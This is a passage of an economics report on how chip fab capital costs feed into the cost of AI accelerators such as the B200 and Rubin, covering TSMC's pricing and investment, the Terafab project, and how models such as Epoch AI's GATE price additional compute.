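| Accelerators per wafer | 18.6 | 18.6 | 0% |
| 16-bit petaflops per accelerator | 2.5 | 4 | +60% |
| 16-bit petaflops per wafer | 47 | 74 | +60% |
| Logic cost per accelerator | $914 | $1,075 | +18% |
| Logic cost per 16-bit petaflop | $366 | $269 | −26% |

The logic cost of 16-bit computing fell by about a quarter, entirely because transistors became cheaper. The number of transistors rose by 62 percent and 16-bit speed by 60 percent, so each transistor does no more 16-bit arithmetic than before.

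Design improves performance a great deal at lower precision. The circuit that multiplies two numbers grows roughly with the square of their length, so a chip can fit several 8-bit multipliers in the space of one 16-bit multiplier. Rubin runs at 17.5 petaflops in 8-bit arithmetic, which lowers its logic cost to $61 per petaflop. valley.town explains that Nvidia doubled the width of the matrix-multiplying units for 8-bit and 4-bit numbers only. Nvidia also moved the circuits that communicate with other chips off the main dies, which left more room for arithmetic. The gain over Blackwell at 8 bits should therefore be about 3.2 times, twice the gain at 16 bits, and the logic cost per operation falls by about 63 percent.

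Nvidia advertises even larger gains for Rubin in 4-bit arithmetic, which Wccftech reports as 5 times Blackwell's speed when running models and 3.5 times when training them. Such figures can depend on sparsity, a method that skips multiplications by zero, as well as on precision. HWCooling gives Rubin's 4-bit speed as 25 petaflops without sparsity and 50 with it. Lower precision is also worth less than the speed ratios suggest if a model loses accuracy or needs 16-bit numbers for part of its work. An economist who measures the compute stock at 8 bits but its usefulness by tasks done at 16 bits would overstate how fast computing is getting cheaper.

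### What an accelerator costs to make and to buy

Logic is a small part of the accelerator's production cost. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* adds up the component costs of one chip. To account for failed packages, it divides the cost of the logic and memory by the packaging yield, which Epoch AI puts between 65 and 95 percent. The breakdown below assumes 80 percent. The logic figure comes from the table above, and the last row is the rest of the total.

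| Component of a B200 | Cost | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Logic dies | $900 | 14% |
| High-bandwidth memory, 192 GB | $2,900 | 45% |
| Packaging | $1,100 | 17% |
| Logic and memory lost in failed packages | $950 | 15% |
| Board, power delivery, assembly and tests | $550 | 9% |
| Total | $6,400 | 100% |

If each component's cost includes its own losses, logic accounts for 18 percent and memory for 56 percent. Epoch AI estimates that, across all chips from the four largest American designers, memory's share of component costs rose by 11 percentage points between early 2024 and late 2025, while logic's share hardly changed.

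Because memory costs so much more than logic, it limits the savings from a better logic die. Rubin has 288 GB of a newer kind of memory, 1.5 times as much as the B200. At the $15 per gigabyte that Epoch AI uses for the B200, Rubin's logic and memory together cost about $5,400, compared with $3,800 for the B200. Rubin's combined cost per 16-bit petaflop is still 11 percent lower, but that is less than half the fall for logic alone. If the newer memory costs more than about $17.30 per gigabyte, the combined cost per 16-bit petaflop does not fall. The combined cost per 8-bit operation still falls by more than half if memory costs $15 per gigabyte.

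Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's gross margin on a B200 at about 80 percent, which implies a selling price of about $32,000. The logic dies make up about 3 percent of that. SemiAnalysis put the margin on the H100 above 85 percent. Nvidia sells most Blackwell chips inside larger systems with lower margins, so its actual margin is probably below 80 percent. The margin also has to pay for research and software. Even so, the selling price is a poor guide to the cost of production, and a change in Nvidia's margin can outweigh any change in the cost of a wafer. If the margin on a B200 fell from 80 to 75 percent, the price would drop by $6,400, as much as the chip costs to make.

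The $6,400 is a sum of prices, so it includes the profits of TSMC and the memory makers. The B200's logic dies would cost about $570 rather than $914 at the estimated resource cost of an N5 wafer.

### The pass-through rule

Suppose the capital cost of wafer capacity rises by a fraction *x*. If capital makes up a share *s*ₖ of the cost of a wafer, the wafer becomes more expensive by *s*ₖ*x*. The logic dies from that wafer rise by the same percentage. If logic makes up a share *s*ₗ of the cost of the accelerator, then

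rise in accelerator cost = *s*ₖ × *s*ₗ × *x*

If capital's share is 40 percent and logic's share is 15 percent, a 40 percent rise in capital cost adds 0.40 × 0.15 × 0.40, or 2.4 percent. The rule holds if the accelerator uses the same amount of wafer as before, yields do not change and the other components cost the same.

The two shares need to be consistent, and Epoch AI calculates logic's share from wafer prices, so the effect depends on how TSMC sets its prices. Flamm describes this with a pass-through rate, the change in price for each dollar of change in cost. It equals one under perfect competition with constant returns to scale, and can be higher or lower when a few firms dominate. If TSMC raises the price only by the dollar increase in cost, *s*ₖ is the capital charge as a share of the wafer's price. For N3 that is about $8,100 out of $20,000, or 41 percent. If TSMC keeps the same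 percentage margin, the price rises in proportion to cost, and *s*ₖ is capital's 62 percent share of the estimated cost. The table applies these shares to the 40 percent increase in capital cost from N3 to N2 in the IBS estimates.

| Case | Capital share | Logic share | Rise in accelerator cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 40% | 15% | 2.4% |
| TSMC adds only the extra dollars | 41% | 13% | 2.1% |
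| TSMC keeps its percentage margin | 62% | 13% | 3.2% |
| Low shares | 42% | 9% | 1.5% |
| High shares | 70% | 19% | 5.3% |

The low case uses depreciation's share of TSMC's cost of revenue and the bottom of Epoch AI's widest range for logic. The high case uses the top of that range and a capital share in line with TechInsights' "well over two-thirds". In every case, a large increase in the capital cost of logic capacity has a small effect on the production cost of an accelerator. If Nvidia passed on the increase without a markup, a 3.2 percent rise in production cost would add about $200, or 0.6 percent, to the $32,000 price of a chip like the B200.

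The rule covers only fabs that make logic chips. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory in their own fabs, on different production lines, and packaging plants also need buildings and machines. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity grew from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 two years later, and expects it to reach 90,000 to 110,000 at the end of 2026. A full version of the rule multiplies each component's share of the accelerator's cost by that component's capital share and the increase in its capital cost, then adds the results.

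Memory is the largest item in that sum. If capital also made up 40 percent of the price of memory, a 10 percent rise in the capital cost of memory capacity would add 2.5 percent to the cost of an accelerator, about as much as a 40 percent rise in the capital cost of logic capacity. Memory prices can also rise without any change in capital cost, because AI companies already buy nearly all the high-bandwidth memory that the industry makes. Bajarin reports that customers have claimed essentially all of the supply into 2028.

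## Why the cost of a whole fab matters in its own right

The cost of a whole fab matters because a company has to buy a lot of leading-edge capacity at once, years before it knows what demand will be, and very few companies can. This affects how much capacity gets built and what its owners charge, even when the cost per unit stays the same. If any company could buy N2 capacity in units of 1,000 wafers a month for $560 million each, and run one unit as cheaply as fifty, an economist would learn nothing more from the $28 billion price of a complete fab. The cost of a wafer already includes its share of the fab, so adding the price of the fab would count it twice.

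### Minimum efficient scale

The minimum efficient scale of a plant is the smallest output at which its average cost is about as low as it can get. Small fabs are expensive partly because nobody can buy a fraction of a machine. In the earlier N5 example, a fab making 1,000 wafers a month would use $23 million worth of an EUV scanner but would have to buy a whole one for $120 million. At 50,000 wafers a month, the fab needs 9.6 scanners and buys ten, which comes to $24 million per 1,000 wafers of monthly capacity. Above that size, rounding up to a whole scanner adds at most about a tenth to the cost of scanners.

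Keeping a machine busy takes an even larger fab if each wafer visits it only once. If the machine handles 100 wafers an hour, the fab would have to process 73,000 a month. IBS and Bajarin both assume 50,000 a month for a 2 nm fab. That is a reasonable working figure for the minimum efficient scale, though it is a planning convention and not a measurement. TSMC originally planned only 20,000 a month in Arizona.

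The N3 and N2 estimates put TSMC's combined capacity at about 270,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026. A fab with a capacity of 50,000 is less than a fifth of that, and TSMC is adding almost three times that fab's capacity in 2026 alone. If TSMC opened one fully equipped fab each time demand caught up with capacity, half a fab, or 25,000 wafers a month of capacity, would be idle on average. This would raise the capital charge per wafer by about 10 percent, or 5 percent if total capacity were twice as large. A company with only one fab would pay, on average, double the normal charge per wafer while it filled the fab at a steady rate.

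TSMC actually adds capacity in smaller steps, because it installs tools in stages and converts old lines. Wei said in October that the company had nearly 20 plants under construction, according to the transcript in 张, although some are for packaging. A model of the world's compute can therefore treat wafer capacity as continuous without much error, unlike a model of a single country or a new producer.

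The steps also don't average out when many fabs open at the same time. *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes this pattern in the memory industry, where high prices lead all the producers to invest, and the industry has often built too much by the time their fabs open.

### Development costs and the number of producers

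A company has to develop a process before it can sell the first wafer, and the development cost is the same however many wafers it then makes. TSMC spent 9 percent of its 2025 revenue, or about $11 billion, on research and administration. If a new node takes $10 billion to develop and its owner recovers the money over five years, ignoring interest, development adds about $1,900 to the cost of each wafer at 90,000 wafers a month. At 20,000 a month it adds $8,300. An N2 wafer has an estimated resource cost of $18,400 before development, with the fab at 85 percent of capacity, so the addition is 45 percent of that cost.

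Customers have fixed costs too. In January 2026 Wei told analysts that customers need two or three years to design a complex chip for a new process and another one or two to reach volume production. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC 'very nervous' about AI bubble concerns despite another record-setting quarter* works out that a large customer choosing Intel at that point would see little commercial effect before 2028 to 2030. Moving a finished design from one foundry to another requires redesigning and retesting much of it. Wei concluded that "it is not money to help you to compete." As head of the dominant producer, he has an obvious reason to discourage competitors, but customers would still have to pay for the design work even if a rival's fab were subsidized.

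High fixed costs leave room for few producers. AMD, which designs processors, announced in 2008 that it would spin off its fabs into a new company, GlobalFoundries. GlobalFoundries stopped developing its 7 nm node in 2018, which left only TSMC, Samsung and Intel pursuing leading-edge logic. CNAS estimates that TSMC makes roughly 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips.

According to CNAS, the memory chip industry had more than 20 significant producers in the 1990s and three main ones in 2026. CNAS attributes the decline to repeated booms and busts, which bankrupted one company after another, rather than to the rising cost of fabs. The two causes are hard to separate, because a memory maker with a new fab still has to bear the capital charge when prices collapse. The larger the fab is relative to the company, the less likely the company is to survive.

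### Markups and scarcity

When there are few producers, each of them can raise the price by making less. In a standard model of competition, named after the economist Cournot, every firm chooses its output while taking the output of the others as given. The result is

(*P* − *C*)/*P* = *s*/ε

where *P* is the price, *C* the firm's marginal cost, *s* its market share and ε the percentage by which demand falls when the price rises by 1 percent. If ε is 2, each of ten equal firms keeps 5 percent of the price as markup, each of three equal firms keeps 17 percent, and a firm with 90 percent of the market keeps 45 percent.

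In the earlier N2 example, $11,600 (39 percent) of the reported $30,000 wafer price is above resource cost. With a 90 percent share, the formula gives that markup if ε is about 2.3. Demand from AI companies is probably much less sensitive to price than that. The logic dies make up only about 3 percent of the price of a B200, so if Nvidia raised its price only by the added cost, doubling the wafer price would make the chip about 3 percent more expensive. TSMC could therefore probably charge its AI customers much more than it does.

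Capacity can also be scarce regardless of how many producers there are. New fabs take two to four years to build, according to CNAS, and until they open, the price can rise until demand matches existing capacity. The part of the markup caused by this shortage should disappear once enough fabs open, but the part that comes from having few producers should remain.

Plenty of evidence points to scarcity. CNAS reports that TSMC's N3 lines ran at about 70 percent of capacity in early 2025 and at or above 100 percent from late 2025, partly because the company delayed maintenance. Customers have booked all N2 capacity through 2028, and TSMC sold out a fourth fab in Arizona before breaking ground. Some memory prices rose more than 600 percent in 2025, far more than any plausible change in the cost of making memory. Renting an Nvidia H100 cost more in spring 2026 than several years earlier, although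 newer chips do much more computing per dollar of manufacturing cost.

TSMC does not raise wafer prices enough to end the shortage. It reportedly turned down requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for more capacity, and CNAS says it reserves some for customers with a long record of steady demand, such as Apple, even at lower prices. One more wafer is therefore worth more to an AI company than TSMC charges for it. Much of the difference goes to chip designers and cloud companies, which sell scarce computing at the price customers will pay. TSMC may be trying to capture more of that difference. *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) cites supply chain sources who noticed the company asserting its bargaining power more openly on its October call.

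### The value of waiting

A fab is hard to sell for anything near its cost if demand disappears, so a company has a reason to wait for better information if it can. Suppose a fab costs $28 billion and has no resale value. Its future earnings are worth $50 billion today if AI demand lasts and $14 billion if demand collapses. At even odds the average is $32 billion, so building now has an expected profit of $4 billion. If the company instead waits a year to learn which case is true and builds only if demand lasts, it has a 50 percent chance of making $22 billion, for an expected profit of $11 billion a year from now. At 10 percent interest that is worth $10 billion today, so waiting is better even though building now would be profitable on average.

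More generally, if demand lasts with probability *p*, building now is worth 50*p* + 14(1 − *p*) − 28, in billions of dollars, and waiting is worth 22*p*/1.1. An ordinary profit calculation favors building when *p* is above 39 percent, but building is worth more than waiting only when *p* is above 88 percent.

Competition weakens this effect. If rivals would take a third of the good-case earnings during the year of delay, the threshold drops from 88 to 45 percent. A company with most of the market can wait more safely than one with close rivals, so having few producers may reduce investment as well as raise markups. It is unclear how much this applies to TSMC. Wei said in October that the company did not want to leave any business to others.

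The same reasoning applies to irreversible investment of any size, but the size of a fab matters because a company cannot test demand with a small, efficient one first. It can still spend in stages. Using Patel and Ahmad's shares, the building accounts for about $5.6 billion of the $28 billion and the tools for the rest. If the company puts up the building and orders tools only once it is confident about demand, it loses at most $5.6 billion in the bad case, compared with $14 billion for the complete fab. Having a building ready also shortens the wait for new capacity, because construction takes years.

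TSMC's management has described the risk in similar terms. Asked in January whether AI demand was real, Wei said he was "very nervous" and that investing without enough care would be a "big disaster to TSMC for sure". He had spent three or four months talking to customers and to the cloud companies that buy from them, and said the cloud companies had shown him that AI was helping their business. By October TSMC was sending its own teams to check on construction and power supply at American data centers. Chip makers were misled during the chip shortage of the COVID-19 pandemic, when customers ordered the same chips twice to be sure of getting them. Manufacturers that expanded in response ended up with idle capacity and large losses.

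CNAS considers this caution a direct cause of the shortage in 2026. TSMC and the main memory makers each spent less on capital in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, despite the boom after ChatGPT's release. The memory makers were losing money at the time, so a lack of cash may explain their lower spending as much as the value of waiting does.

### Spending and revenue at TSMC

TSMC plans to raise its capital spending by about half in 2026, but that spending should hardly change as a share of revenue. In 2025 the company spent $40.9 billion, or 33 percent of its $122.4 billion in revenue. For 2026 it plans to spend $60 to $64 billion, up from its first plan of $52 to $56 billion. It expects revenue to grow by about 44 percent, to roughly $176 billion, so capital spending would be 34 to 36 percent of revenue. If rising fab costs were choking off investment, as some readers of Rock's law have predicted,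 TSMC should be either cutting its spending or devoting a growing share of revenue to it.

Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reports that TSMC kept its 2026 capital budget unchanged when it raised its revenue forecast on October 15. The company gave no figure for 2027 but expects to spend significantly more from 2026 to 2028 than in the previous three years. On November 10 its board approved another $40.9 billion of capital projects, according to 钛媒体's *台积电批准409亿美元资本预算，用于长期产能扩张*. TSMC will spend that money over several years, and the amount matches its 2025 spending only by coincidence.

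Two days later Bank of America forecast that TSMC's capital spending would be $83 billion in 2027, with a possible range of $80 to $90 billion (钛媒体's *美银：预计台积电2027年资本开支或达900亿美元，先进制程扩产加速* summarizes the research note). To keep the ratio of capital spending to revenue at the 2026 midpoint of 35 percent, revenue would have to grow by about 34 percent, to $236 billion.

TSMC can also pay for this without borrowing much. In the third quarter of 2026, its operations brought in NT$920 billion, more than twice its capital spending of NT$443 billion. It held about $126 billion in cash and securities, enough for four 2 nm fabs at the IBS price. The price of one such fab equaled 23 percent of TSMC's revenue in 2025 and will equal 16 percent in 2026, so fabs are becoming cheaper relative to the company's revenue.

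These figures show that rising fab costs need not reduce investment. But they come from the most successful producer during a boom, and part of its revenue growth comes from higher prices. If revenue fell by a third while the fabs under construction still needed $62 billion, the ratio would rise to 53 percent. A $28 billion fab would cost a company with $10 billion in annual revenue almost three years of sales. So far, the expense of fabs seems to have limited total investment less than it has limited the number of companies investing.

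### Terafab

High wafer prices should attract new producers. The largest attempt to enter the market so far is Terafab, a complex that Elon Musk's companies SpaceX and Tesla plan to build in Grimes County, Texas. It would make and package logic and memory chips on one site for Tesla's cars and robots and SpaceX's planned data centers in space. Musk announced the project in March 2026, and press reports have since given very different figures for it.

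In early May, a public notice put the investment in SpaceX's proposed Terafab chip plant at $55 billion or more, rising to $119 billion if SpaceX completes further phases, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX Flags at Least $55 Billion Investment in Chip Plant* (2026). County commissioners approved a tax abatement on June 3, and Texas Border Business' *SpaceX’s Proposed $55 Billion Terafab Project Moves Forward in Texas* cites county documents in which the $55 billion covers the initial phase. But the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Announces SpaceX Expansion In Grimes County* (2026) gives just over $16.8 billion for the first phase. The state and the county may divide the project differently, or SpaceX may have reduced the first phase.

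The capacity target is even larger. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's Terafab targets 1 million wafers a month after 2032* repeats a report that Terafab has informally told equipment makers it is aiming for 1 million wafers a month after 2032, with about 700,000 for memory and more than 300,000 for logic. The next table converts the budgets into wafers at the IBS price for 2 nm capacity, as if all the money went to logic.

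| Date in 2026 | Figure | Amount | Logic wafers a month at the IBS price |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | First phase, state announcement | $16.8 billion | 30,000 |
| May | Initial phase, county documents | $55 billion | 98,000 |
| May | All phases | $119 billion | 213,000 |
| November | Target after 2032, logic only | $168 billion (calculated) | 300,000 |

The first phase would have less capacity than a standard 2 nm fab, which produces 50,000 wafers a month, and less still once part of the money goes to memory and packaging. Even the full budget would not pay for the target's logic capacity, which exceeds TSMC's entire N3 and N2 capacity at the end of 2026. Dividing $119 billion by a million wafers a month gives $119 million per 1,000 wafers of monthly capacity, less than CSET's figure for TSMC's 16/12 nm node. Memory capacity may be cheaper than logic, but the budget and the target are almost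 certainly for different projects.

SpaceX has also kept its freedom to stop. Its filing for its stock market listing, quoted by Electrek (2026), describes only a general framework with Tesla and leaves spending and deadlines to later agreements. Neither Tesla nor Intel, which joined the project as a partner, has to stay. The newsletter capefearadvisors, in *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, points out that withdrawing is cheapest in the early years, whereas giving up a completed campus could mean repaying hundreds of millions of dollars in tax relief. A company that valued the option to wait would behave this way. SpaceX also told investors that it expects to keep buying a significant share of its computing hardware from outside suppliers.

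Terafab can avoid some of the barriers to entry. Its owners would buy the chips themselves, so it does not have to win customers away from TSMC, although it still depends on demand for their robots and data centers. It can also avoid developing its own process. Tom's Hardware expects the first stage to use Intel's 14A process (*Elon Musk's massive Terafab chip-making facility starts to take shape*). The time needed to reach production is harder to reduce. On October 20 Musk gave the third quarter of 2028 as the target for volume production, a schedule he called "very aggressive", with "big error bars" (Deccan Chronicle's *SpaceX and Tesla's Terafab Targets 2028 For Volume Chip Production, Says Musk* (2026)). He plans a first test chip for May or June 2027.

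Musk's companies have meanwhile been negotiating with TSMC, the producer they hoped to depend on less. Musk confirmed the talks in early October, then said that SpaceX and Tesla would build and run Terafab themselves and that TSMC could at most rent part of it. On October 15 Wei said that TSMC had sent a team to assess sites in Texas and was discussing whether it could use Terafab's capacity, but that it would have to operate any fab it took part in. By November 3 Musk was reconsidering, according to supply chain sources cited in 凤凰网's *马斯克拟与台积电重谈Terafab合作 晶圆厂运营权成谈判焦点* (2026). New talks might give TSMC the main role in building and running the fab, and could cover joint investment and packaging. The two sides had not settled who would own the fab or how much each would invest.

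## How economic models of AI price additional compute

None of the models compared here has a variable for the cost of a fab. In Epoch AI's GATE model, compute costs more when the world's stock of it grows faster. In other models, compute grows at a fixed rate or anyone can buy it at a constant price. Rising fab costs can still affect all of these models through chip prices, and how much that matters depends on the modeler's question.

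### The compute stock in GATE

*GATE* simulates the world economy as AI takes over more and more tasks. An imaginary social planner divides each year's output among consumption, ordinary capital, computing hardware, and research on hardware and software to maximize the long-run welfare of a typical household. Epoch AI chose a planner to avoid assuming how companies in the AI industry compete.

Hardware efficiency, *H*, is the number of operations per year that a dollar of hardware can perform. It starts at 10¹⁸ and grows by 27.5 percent a year at first, which doubles it about every two and a half years. Growth depends only weakly on research spending, as doubling the hardware research budget raises the growth rate by about a tenth. Growth slows as *H* approaches a physical limit, which Epoch AI puts at 10²³. A higher *H* applies only to newly bought chips, whereas better software makes the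 whole installed stock more useful.

The compute stock, *Q*, is in operations per year. Epoch AI assumes that 30 percent of it disappears annually. The figure comes from the Titan supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, where graphics chips lasted an average of 2.8 years before failing. If *x* is the compute added each year as a share of the stock, then

yearly change in *Q* = *xQ* − 0.3*Q*

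With *x* at 0.3, the additions only replace what fails.

### The cost of expanding quickly

The model's equation 7 gives the total spending, *I*, needed to add compute at a given speed. In terms of *x*, it is

*I* = *Q*/(χ*aH*) × [(1 + *ax*)^χ − 1]

The adjustment timescale, *a*, is in years, and the exponent χ (chi) sets how steeply costs rise with speed. If χ were 1, the equation would reduce to *I* = *xQ*/*H*, the quantity of new compute times a fixed price. To find the marginal cost, differentiate *I* with respect to the compute added, *xQ*:

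marginal cost = (1/*H*) × (1 + *ax*)^(χ − 1)

The first factor is the base price of a unit of compute, and the second is a multiple that depends only on how fast the stock is expanding. With the default values *a* = 2 years and χ = 4, the multiple is (1 + 2*x*)³. The table also shows the average multiple, which is total spending divided by what the same compute would cost at the base price. The last column multiplies the $30,000 price of an H100 by the marginal multiple.

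| Gross additions a year, *x* | Marginal multiple | Average multiple | One more H100's worth of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | $30,000 |
| 0.3 (replacement only) | 4.1 | 2.3 | $123,000 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 3.75 | $240,000 |
| 1 | 27 | 10 | $810,000 |
| 1.5 | 64 | 21 | $1,920,000 |

The last row is close to the current rate of expansion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. This is a continuous growth rate of ln 3.3, or 119 percent a year. Adding 30 percentage points for failures gives an *x* of about 1.5. Epoch AI solves the model in one-year steps, and if a whole year's additions are measured against the stock at the start of the year, *x* is 2.6 and the multiple is 238.

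Neither parameter comes from data on chip costs. The two years for *a* come from VerWey's study of 635 fab construction projects between 1990 and 2020. Those projects took 1.6 to 2.2 years from construction to production, depending on the region. Fabs therefore affect the model through how long they take to build, not how much they cost. Epoch AI chose the value of χ by judgment, using 2 for ordinary capital and reasoning that the supply chain for AI chips must be much harder to expand. Users can set χ anywhere from 3 to 5 and *a* from 1 to 4 years. At the present speed of expansion, these ranges allow any multiple from about 6 to 2,400.

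One of the paper's examples could mislead a user who is choosing these values. In it, *a* is one year, costs are quadratic (χ = 2), and investing 100 percent of the current stock in a year loses about 70 percent of the investment to adjustment costs. But the equation gives a loss of 27 percent. If the stock is worth $100 billion and buyers spend $100 billion, (1 + *x*)² = 3, so *x* is 0.73 and they get chips worth $73 billion. If the 100 percent refers to the chips installed instead of the money spent, the loss is 33 percent. The 70 percent is probably the share that remains after adjustment costs. To get a 70 percent loss on $100 billion of spending, a user would have to set *a* to about 16 years. Epoch AI's online documentation, which still had the same equation and compute defaults in November 2026, repeats the example.

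The multiple also overstates the planner's cost over time. Because the cost depends on additions relative to the stock, a larger stock this year makes the same additions cheaper next year. When *x* is 1, an extra unit costs 27 times the base price but saves about 9 times today's base price on the following year's additions, after allowing for failures and better hardware. In reality, installed chips don't help factories make more chips. The model uses the installed stock as a proxy for manufacturing capacity, which it does not track.

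### What the starting price already includes

Nobody pays $1.9 million for an additional H100. The figure is too high because of how Epoch AI chose the starting value of *H*. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 3 × 10²² a year. The main text of *GATE* gives its price as $30,000 and the appendix as $40,000, and both work out to roughly 10¹⁸ operations a year per dollar. In the equation, 1/*H* is the price when the stock is hardly expanding. But buyers paid those prices during a boom, so the prices already included any extra cost from the boom. Multiplying them by 64 counts that extra cost twice.

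Recent chip prices don't fit the literal reading either. Nvidia's B200, at roughly $32,000, performs 2.5 times as many 16-bit operations as an H100, which makes each operation 57 to 68 percent cheaper, depending on which H100 price is right. This improvement took about two years, while the stock was roughly tripling annually, and was faster than the 27.5 percent a year that Epoch AI assumes. The rise in H100 rents that CNAS reported is better evidence of a multiple. It suggests that compute was scarcer than chip prices implied, but by far less than a factor of 64.

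A more sensible reading treats the market price as the marginal cost at the present speed, *x*₀, and uses the curve only for changes from there:

relative marginal cost = [(1 + *ax*) / (1 + *ax*₀)]^(χ − 1)

With *x*₀ at 1.5, the marginal cost rises by 95 percent if growth speeds up until the stock grows 5.5-fold a year (*x* = 2), and falls by 58 percent if growth slows until the stock doubles each year (*x* = 1). Steady growth at the present rate leaves the multiple unchanged, so the price of compute falls as *H* rises, which is consistent with the trend in chip prices.

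Even this version is hard to believe when the industry expands much faster or slower than it does now. It implies that with very slow expansion, the base price of an H100 would be about $470 ($30,000 divided by 64). SemiAnalysis's estimate of Nvidia's margin implies that the chip costs up to $4,500 to produce. Slower growth would not remove nine-tenths of the cost of its silicon, memory and packaging, so the default curve is probably too steep.

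The size of the starting stock partly hides this problem. Epoch AI assumes that 10²⁸ operations a year of compute were available for running AI systems at the beginning of 2025, equal to about 320,000 H100s. It had estimates of 10²⁹ and 3 × 10²⁹ for the world's total, but used a tenth of the lower one because it expected much of the compute to be unavailable for AI. By Epoch AI's later count, chip makers had sold almost 7 million H100-equivalents by then. The model assumes that AI companies spent $200 billion in 2024. If the smaller figure is the whole stock, that budget produces gross additions of 128 percent a year, not far from what actually happened. If the stock is instead the almost 7 million in the later count, the same budget adds 37 percent before failures and only about 7 percent after them. Tripling that larger stock in a year, as the industry did in 2025, would require spending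 at a rate of more than $5 trillion a year.

The market price of an H100 also overstates the chip's cost to a planner. Most of that price is Nvidia's gross margin, and the profit in the margin is a transfer between people rather than a use of resources. The margin also pays for research, but the model already counts hardware research separately, at $100 billion a year. If *H* were based on production cost alone, it would start at about 7 × 10¹⁸, seven times the default. Adding the cost of servers, networks and buildings, which the H100's price excludes, would lower it again. *GATE* mentions these extra costs but leaves them out of *H*. Epoch AI lets users vary the starting value tenfold in either direction, which covers both corrections.

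### How fab costs could enter GATE

If the capital cost of wafer capacity doubled while *H* and *x* stayed the same, the marginal cost of compute in the model would not change. A user would have to lower *H* by hand to reflect the higher cost. The increase in capital cost from N3 to N2 raises the production cost of an accelerator by about 3 percent, so *H* would be about 3 percent lower, a reduction equal to roughly six weeks of progress at the default growth rate.

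Epoch AI could fairly reply that its trend for *H* already includes rising fab costs. The returns to hardware research are estimated from data on graphics chips sold between 2006 and 2022. Fabs became much more expensive over that period, and the price of each chip had to cover its share, but compute per dollar still rose. This defense holds as long as the balance between capital costs and computing power per wafer stays about the same. If capital costs accelerate, or if designers run out of ways to get more computing from a wafer, *H* should grow more slowly. The equation for *H* has no term for either change, so growth in *H* slows only as *H* rises.

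Epoch AI could also argue that the model is meant to show broad patterns. Its documentation recommends using the simulations that way and warns that the quantities are much less reliable. It lists the compute needed for full automation and the returns to research among the settings that matter most, but not adjustment costs. A 3 percent rise in the cost of a chip would also hardly affect the planner's choices, given how much it is willing to pay for speed. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* puts the best level of AI investment for 2025 in the simulations at $25 trillion, about 50 times the amount announced for Stargate, OpenAI's data center project. If all of that went into hardware, the default curve and starting stock would give the planner chips worth only about $54 billion at H100 prices.

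The paper's conclusion lists advanced chip manufacturing capacity among the constraints that its adjustment costs may not fully capture.

They may not, partly because the equation measures speed in operations, while a fab makes wafers. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips it makes with Google, doubled in computing power from the second to the third quarter of 2026. The number of chips rose by about 65 percent, and computing power per chip rose by 21 percent. The equation applies an adjustment cost to both increases. If every wafer suddenly carried twice the computing power, *x* would double and the multiple would jump, even though nobody had to build a fab or order a machine. A model can separate the two only if it includes fab capacity as its own stock.

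### Davidson's takeoff model

*GATE*'s treatment of automation is based on Tom Davidson's 2023 model. Davidson asked how long AI would take to go from automating about a fifth of tasks to all of them. In his model, more training compute automates more tasks, so the answer depends on how much more compute full automation requires and how fast compute grows. *GATE* uses this compute gap and Davidson's estimate of the returns to hardware research, and adds a planner who chooses investment and pays adjustment costs.

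Rising fab capital costs would enter through the estimate of returns. Davidson divided the growth of computing per dollar by the growth of cumulative research spending and got 5.2, which means that computing per dollar rises 37-fold with each doubling of cumulative research spending. If more expensive fabs offset part of each improvement, the return would be lower. The reduction would have to be large to stand out, because the estimate's range of 4.3 to 7.1 already covers rises from 20-fold to 137-fold.

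Davidson could give the same answer as Epoch AI, that prices from 2006 to 2022 already reflected the cost of fabs. A better answer is that uncertainty about how much compute is needed affects timing far more than any plausible effect of fab costs. Davidson's median estimate of the compute needed to train an AI that can do every task was 10³⁶ operations, and Epoch AI now allows a range from 10³³ to 10⁴¹. That range spans eight factors of ten, while a 3 percent rise in the cost of chips is about a seventieth of one.

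### Compute that grows at a fixed rate

Some models leave out the price of compute. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) studies whether two rival countries could keep an agreement to pause the development of advanced AI. In Gan's example, compute doubles every six months, even during the pause. The lagging country starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up if it broke the agreement on the first day. After two years of pause, it would have enough compute to catch up in less than six months. The leading country would then have less time to respond, so monitoring would have to be tighter and more expensive. In the example, both countries gain from the agreement until month 18.9.

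Rising fab capital costs would slow the growth of compute for a given budget. If compute doubled every 12 months instead, it would not reach the example's month 18.9 level until month 38, so the agreement to pause could last longer.

*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) works out how fast spending on the largest training runs had to grow. Their compute doubled every six months while chips became twice as efficient every two years, so spending had to nearly triple each year. Compute in Gan's example grows at the same rate, fourfold a year. If *H* grows by 27.5 percent a year, as in GATE, spending on new chips has to grow 3.1-fold annually.

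If spending started at $200 billion a year, it would rise about sixfold over 18.9 months, to $1.2 trillion, which is a large but not absurd amount. Gan could reasonably say that the growth rate can be an assumption over such a short period, and the paper does present its numbers as a scenario, not as estimates. That defense is weaker for the proposal Gan wants to test, a five-year pause that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, designed. Over five years, compute would double ten times, which multiplies it by 1,024 and spending by about 300. Spending would reach $61 trillion a year, more than half of the world's present output. If rising fab costs stopped *H* from improving at all, spending would exceed that entire output. Compute growth would have to slow long before then, and a model with a fixed growth rate cannot show when.

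### Compute at a constant price

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, ask whether AI could make the world economy grow by more than 30 percent a year. In one of their models, society saves a share *s* of its output and spends part of that on AI workers, each of which does the work of one person. An AI worker costs *c* dollars in computing hardware and electricity, however many society buys. Growth exceeds 30 percent a year if

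*c* ≤ *s*^(10/7) × $150,000

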